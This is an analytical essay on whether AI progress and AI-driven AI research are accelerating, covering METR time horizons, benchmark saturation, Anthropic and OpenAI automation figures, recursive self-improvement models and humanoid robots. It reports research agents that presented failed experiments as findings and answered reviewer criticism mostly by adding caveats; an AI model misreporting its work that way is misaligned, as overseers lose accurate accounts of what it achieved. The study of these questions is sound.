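METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires many tasks that are too hard for the model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that the 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's David Rein told people reading an acceleration into the chart that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really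 mean it".

METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update and warned that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), compared with 89 days in the January estimates.

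Comparisons of individual models also give no sign that doublings are still getting shorter. Shivam gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Over the 17 months from then to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every three months. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it doubled about every 3.7 months, if a working week is 40 hours. The longer doubling time doesn't show a slowdown, because the comparisons mix different suites and the last figure is rounded. A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, the same steady rate that Musk forecast to Diamandis.

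### Could the 2024 speed-up be an illusion?

METR's method treats a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 as the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the first jump is much easier than the second. Models crossed most of that range in 2024, when the best horizons went from about 4 minutes to 40. Some of that year's apparent speed-up may therefore be an artifact of the scale. The scale can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

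*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looked instead at errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR's average ignores failed attempts and treats each task's time as exactly known. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would affect it. For example, if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

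METR also fitted other curves to the data for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, so those data showed no sign of growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. METR rejects a logistic curve too, because it has seen no slowing, but it admits that tiny differences in the data would greatly change the level at which such a curve flattens out.

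### What the Epoch index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

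A steady gain in points each year is compatible with a time horizon that keeps doubling, though it may look like slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five.

| Points a year | Months per doubling of the 80% horizon |
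|---|---|
| 8 (before April 2024) | 7.5 |
| 14 (Epoch AI, since September 2024) | 4.3 |
| 16.4 (OpenAI, since August 2025) | 3.7 |

These doubling times are close to METR's for the same periods, but they aren't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested. They do show how "AI progress has sped up" and "AI progress is steady" can both be true, since the first claim compares the years before and after 2024 and the second compares the years since. To support a claim in late 2026 that AI is still accelerating, someone would need evidence that progress has been faster this year than last. The gap between 14 and 16.4 points would be some evidence, but it is small and compares two versions of the index over different periods.

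### Anthropic's steeper line

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, including Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was more cautious overall. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

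The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the results for the public models alone. He thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included.

The main objection also rests on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. When the model was new, Todd raised a similar possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and doubted that Anthropic could sustain such an increase in computing power.

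Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't examine it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

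Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can improve much faster than before, but its gains don't raise the industry's best score until it overtakes the leader. Naam thinks this explains much of the rise, and METR accepts that it might. Results from 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations, because once Anthropic is in front, the frontier would have to rise as fast as Anthropic improves. For now, the 1.9 figure covers only Anthropic, and the industry-wide evidence for a second acceleration is much weaker.

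### Ordinary work

All these measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes and never involve working with anyone else, and that its estimates of how long the tasks take humans come from a small, biased sample. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. METR acknowledges most of the limits on its tasks. These limits affect what a 16-hour horizon means more than how fast the horizon grows, unless AI is improving at messy work at a different pace.

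AI progress may be speeding up. For one task in METR's November update, models designed AI tests for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

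OpenAI has measured its agents on its own staff's research tasks. According to *Research acceleration*, their success rate between March and October 2026 rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. But they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are much shorter than a week's work.

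Naam finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. He calculates that agents reach it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while METR's trend implies many hours. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters would have predicted. This change is hard to interpret, because researchers may have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the success rates would understate progress. Still, the figures make it risky to assume that when time horizons double on METR's tasks, they also double in office work.

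### Tests that models outgrow

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that models must learn as they go. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Live Science reports that the top score was 30.2% on 24 July, while people typically scored close to 100%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

In percentage points, progress more than tripled, from about 7 points a month before 24 July to about 24 afterwards. But any score limited to between 0% and 100% tends to follow an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle, even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Odds avoid this problem. A score of 0.5% means one success for every 199 failures, and 62.7% means about 1.7 successes for each failure. If the three scores are treated as success rates, the odds grew about threefold a month both before and after 24 July.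 Measured this way, progress did not speed up, though two intervals are weak evidence.

On the same day, the foundation also gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.9%, using the same model with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and helps it keep track of what has happened. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the 99.9% came from one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Either score may be useful, since customers also use models with software around them. But comparing the 99.9% with another company's standard score would credit the model with an improvement in the harness.

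Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, approached the maximum almost as quickly. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI then declared the set saturated. In between, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But a correction of that size couldn't account for the whole rise. A saturated test no longer shows how fast models are improving, so researchers who want to detect acceleration have to replace their tests every year or so.

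### Mathematics and release dates

The most famous mathematical result behind Musk's July claim is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that move points using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the move. A counterexample is a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so others can confirm it by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points. Shivam reports that someone found the counterexample with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it "a big day" once the proof had been checked.

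The other results are less well documented. Wallstreetcn doesn't say who has verified the claims about the unit distance conjecture and Erdős's primitive sets. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of five leading problems in quantum information theory and took 90 minutes on a 20-year-old problem in statistics. Mathematicians can check a proof however it was found, so each claim may well become better established.

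Even if every proof is correct, the list isn't a good measure of acceleration. A problem counts as unsolved until it is fully solved, so steadily improving models will solve none for years and then several in quick succession. People also share the models' successes but not their failures. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, despite the solutions to famous problems.

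Shorter gaps between releases are weaker evidence still. Shivam says OpenAI's have shrunk from over 400 days to under 100, much as Anthropic's have. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year, a company that releases a model every six months adds about 7 points each time, and one that releases every two months adds about 2.3, so the pace of progress is the same. A company can also delay a release while its models keep improving. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October and had released none of them when METR described them in November.

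### Computing power and its limits

Progress can speed up without help from AI if companies spend more or find a better way to train models, and both have happened. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in December 2024, and reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A new training method can raise the pace for a while and then stop producing gains.

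Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year while efficiency tripled annually. Multiplied together, these give about an 11-fold annual increase in what the company could do with its computers, close to the tenfold annual growth of METR's horizon. The match may be partly luck, but it means that growing budgets and better software could account for the steady trend without any strengthening feedback loop, though AI may have contributed to the better software.

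Growing budgets explain an acceleration only if they start growing faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration. Both findings can be true because a company also pays for staff, data and experiments. The economists leave open how much of the gain came from AI, while METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research.

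Spending can't keep rising this fast for long. Another two years of 77% growth would take the four companies' investment to about $2.3 trillion in 2028. Data centres also need a lot of electricity, and power plants and grid connections often take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, can draw about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only three companies make in quantity, and new chip and memory factories also take years to build. A shortage of power, chips or memory can leave the others unused.

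Slower growth in computing power would not stop progress, because software would still improve. If computing power grew by only 50% a year while efficiency kept tripling, the combined increase would fall from about 11-fold a year to 4.5-fold. If horizons kept pace with that increase, they would double about every six months instead of every 3.6 months. Efficiency might also improve more slowly, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

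## Is AI speeding up AI research?

If computing power grows more slowly, AI progress will depend more on better software, which AI can help to write. Good's intelligence explosion starts when a machine designs a better machine, so the most direct test of whether it has begun is how much AI research is already done by AI, and how much that speeds it up. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own work and decide what to publish.

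Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Musk had gone further in March, saying that humans were already dropping out of the process, if the summary of his interview is right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its successor entirely on its own, and adds, "We are not there yet." Amodei's statement is consistent with this definition only if he means that AI does a growing part of the work.

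### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because automatic tools, not people, produced some of the rest. Its leaders have also claimed 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

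The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much more work gets done. If an office's staff began dictating their letters, software would type all of them, but the office might send no more than before. Anthropic's figure for output is more informative. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had hardly changed. But the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

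Even if the code were just as good, research might speed up much less than coding. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which a researcher spends 30 writing code, 10 checking it, 40 waiting for experiments to finish, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI lets her write the same code eight times as fast, the project takes about 74 hours, which is only 1.36 times as fast. She might instead keep writing for 30 hours and produce eight times as much code. The project would then take at least 100 hours, and 170 if she checked all the code at her old pace. The extra code would be worth having only if it made the research better.

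Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and employees have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Claude now does some of the review, checking each proposed change for bugs. When Anthropic tested this automated review on old code, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't save four years of anyone's time.

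OpenAI reports a similar surge in activity. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But an agent may achieve much more or much less in a day than a person does. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown considerably, and that alone would have allowed more experiments.

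### Asking the engineers

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

People can be badly wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they took 19% longer (the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

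That finding of a slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the benefit was probably larger, since many developers wouldn't submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. In a METR survey from May 2026, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

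The trials are too old to measure current AI, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

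### Research with a score

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that AI may greatly improve one part of a process while the rest stays the same. If the improved part accounts for half the cost of training, making it 52 times as efficient cuts the total cost by only about half. The paper predicts "growth spurts" when AI first takes on a new part of the work, followed by slower progress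 unless AI begins to improve the other parts too.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

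In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In October, the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length. If they still needed help as often, they completed fewer than 18% of the tasks unaided. OpenAI can fairly say that its system is able to do such tasks, but with this record it would need a lot of supervision.

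### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no scoring rule. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up the answers.

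For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The human authors then graded each paper as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were much like those of the human authors, but they gave up on these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders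 later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 collaborators to predict the outcome. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most of the collaborators also expected the agents to get stuck on a technical error, so they underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A third agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, repeated one of the projects and failed in much the same ways, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model. Both models have since been overtaken, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on newer ones.

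How much weak judgement matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If that is right, AI could speed up most of the work without having such an idea. But the agents in the study couldn't tell a promising approach from a dead end, and researchers have to do that every week even when they are making incremental improvements. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a score.

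### What does it mean for Claude to lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

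Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is a generous word for AL4, because Claude directs how the task is done but someone else chooses the task.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the figure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own employees.

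The share of work that Claude leads rose very fast, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this doesn't measure how much research sped up. If that work used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, research would be 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed. Claude's help with the rest of the work would raise that figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

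Humans still do most of the choosing of what to work on. High-level planning is a very small share of what agents write at OpenAI, although the use of agents has grown in every type of research work there. Anthropic has tested whether Claude's judgement is improving, using 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

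Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know beforehand which of their decisions are mistakes, so they can't use Claude's advice only for those. The test shows progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

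### How much faster is AI progress?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI. This seems to conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Globaia, an educational website, dates METR's study to August–October 2026, so a much later study period can't explain the difference.

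Both findings could still be right. METR estimated the whole speedup, including any part that came from extra staff, data or experiments. If the pace doubled and AI caused three-quarters of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.75 times as fast, which is large but not a doubling. A doubling that lasted only a few months also might not count as sustained.

Other evidence also suggests a moderate effect. In the spring, Todd judged that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. In Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart of research tasks, reliable performance improved only slowly after June, which gives no sign of a rapidly strengthening feedback loop.

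### Is the loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI would have to help for progress to keep speeding up with no additional researchers or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their model, it occurs if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research, which is r in the earlier model. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
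2. The proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This number is the hardest to measure.
3. The number of points gained from more efficient software. They use 6.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point, continuously compounded. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to make the next doubling as quick as the last. To meet this threshold, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

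To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that the older model gave no benefit and use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll, though they think it very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, but self-sustaining acceleration requires 100%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

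The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. The first row of the table gives the paper's own figures, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own figures | 15% | 9% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who are a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
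| The whole gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

All of these changes are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and another of tenfold growth in efficiency. The last row is extreme, but they expect AI's contribution per point to have risen, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Still, they had already chosen a generous figure for the productivity gain, so the loop is more likely below the threshold than above it.

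There is one sign that it is strengthening. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and companies don't usually devote so much computing to something useless. But this also means that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. If software efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

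Passing the threshold might not transform much outside AI research, either. AI could keep getting better at making software more efficient, where a computer can check the result, but improve more slowly at work whose success is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Haven't tools always made better tools?

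Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor, objects that people have always used tools to make better tools. Machinists used lathes to build more accurate lathes, and engineers use computers to design chips. Cunningham and colleagues agree that most technologies have such feedback loops and that AI has long had them.

Those earlier feedback loops did not lead to runaway progress, because each advance made the next one harder to find. Better tools, such as improved lathes, also helped workers without adding to their number.

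AI could be different because it can do some of the researchers' own work, so better AI also increases the research effort. This adds a second loop to the ordinary one, and together they could pass the threshold even though the ordinary loop falls well short. Crowcroft is right that AI's help with AI research is not, on its own, evidence of an intelligence explosion. But that doesn't rule one out, because no earlier tool could take over inventing its successor.

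### The forecast for 2028

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on how soon AI might take over that job. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In May, Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

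Other forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025. METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They were answering a different question, and they had not seen the 2026 models.

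Pachocki and Clark work for companies that can attract investors by seeming close to a breakthrough, though Hinton and Bengio work for neither. Pachocki has also argued against his company's immediate commercial interest. On the weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern, he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

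The extrapolation is weakest for research that has no score to measure progress. Kirgis and colleagues chose projects that had taken human researchers months, but lack of time was not why the agents failed. One agent finished its first version three and a half hours before the deadline, was given another 24 hours, and still produced a paper that its own AI reviewer would have rejected.

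## Are robots arriving as fast as software?

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run copies on thousands of computers the same day. A robot also needs a body, which somebody has to build, ship and repair. Musk's "supersonic tsunami" covers robotics as well as AI, and in the talk where he first used the phrase he predicted a billion humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots a year. Rapid progress on software tasks supports only the AI part of his claim. The robotics part depends on what robots can do in places that are new to them, and on how many robots there are.

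### From camera images to movements

A traditional factory robot repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and puts out movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe the model of that name from their company, Physical Intelligence. In outline, it works like this:

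1. The company starts with a model that can already interpret pictures and text. Theirs has about four billion weights.
2. The model receives recent images from several cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
3. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", produces a short sequence of movements.
4. The robot often carries out only the first part of the sequence, then looks again and plans the next.

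Most of the training data for such models comes from demonstrations, in which people steer robots through a task. Their methods vary, and if half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their movements will knock the cup over. π0.7 also learns from the robots' own attempts, including failures. To keep it from copying the failures, Ai and colleagues label the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and then ask the finished model for fast work of the highest quality. A second model generates an image of what the scene should look like a moment later, because an instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify how to grip the handle.

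Robots can also practise in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian company Figure, says that the company trained one part of its control system in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, varying them so that the skills would carry over to real robots. Recordings of people can be enough to teach a robot to find its way around a home. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned to follow commands such as "Walk to the kitchen table" without any robot demonstrations.

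### Unfamiliar homes, unfamiliar robots

In September 2026, Figure published a test of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were not used in training. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot had to put scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make beds. It fully completed the task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar model that wasn't pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The Taiwanese site NOWnews reports that, across the 420 trials, the success rates were 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. If success at one chore doesn't affect the others, a robot would complete all three about 17% of the time (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.40).

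These are the company's own figures, and no outside group has confirmed them. The homes were new to the robot, but Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure had trained it on the same tasks elsewhere.

Physical Intelligence instead tested its model, π0.7, on a different robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial machine, although the company had collected no folding data with that machine. Ai and colleagues say this matched the first attempts of expert human operators steering the machine. They also got a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer by talking it through the steps.

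Outside researchers have tested the company's earlier model, π0.5, with less impressive results. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), on tasks from its training, it took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar in 87% of attempts, but never fit an object onto a square peg. On new tasks, its average success rate was 24%. Its successes included closing a microwave, and its failures included closing a laptop lid. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording the instruction cut the success rate of a two-armed version by 64%, and replacing it with random English words cut the rate by 91%. Neither change had much effect on an older kind of model, probably because it was ignoring the instructions.

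π0.7 may do better, since its training included much more varied instructions. But customers still adapt the company's models before using them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for outside developers in October, has them upload their own data and train the model further on it.

### How many robots are there?

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint Research, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports another estimate of nearly 25,000.

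Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Three Chinese companies made about 75% of that quarter's shipments: AgiBot (28.8%), Unitree (26.1%) and UBTECH (19.8%).

Few of these robots seem to do the work Musk has in mind. Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to shops, amusement parks and public transport, and describes the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses as mostly experimental. AgiBot should have about 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese amusement parks by the end of the year. A robot that greets visitors may well be worth its cost, but perhaps partly as an attraction. Unitree is strong in education and research. But in one project in Chinese pharmacies, robots from a smaller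 company, Galbot, have moved from a trial to everyday use.

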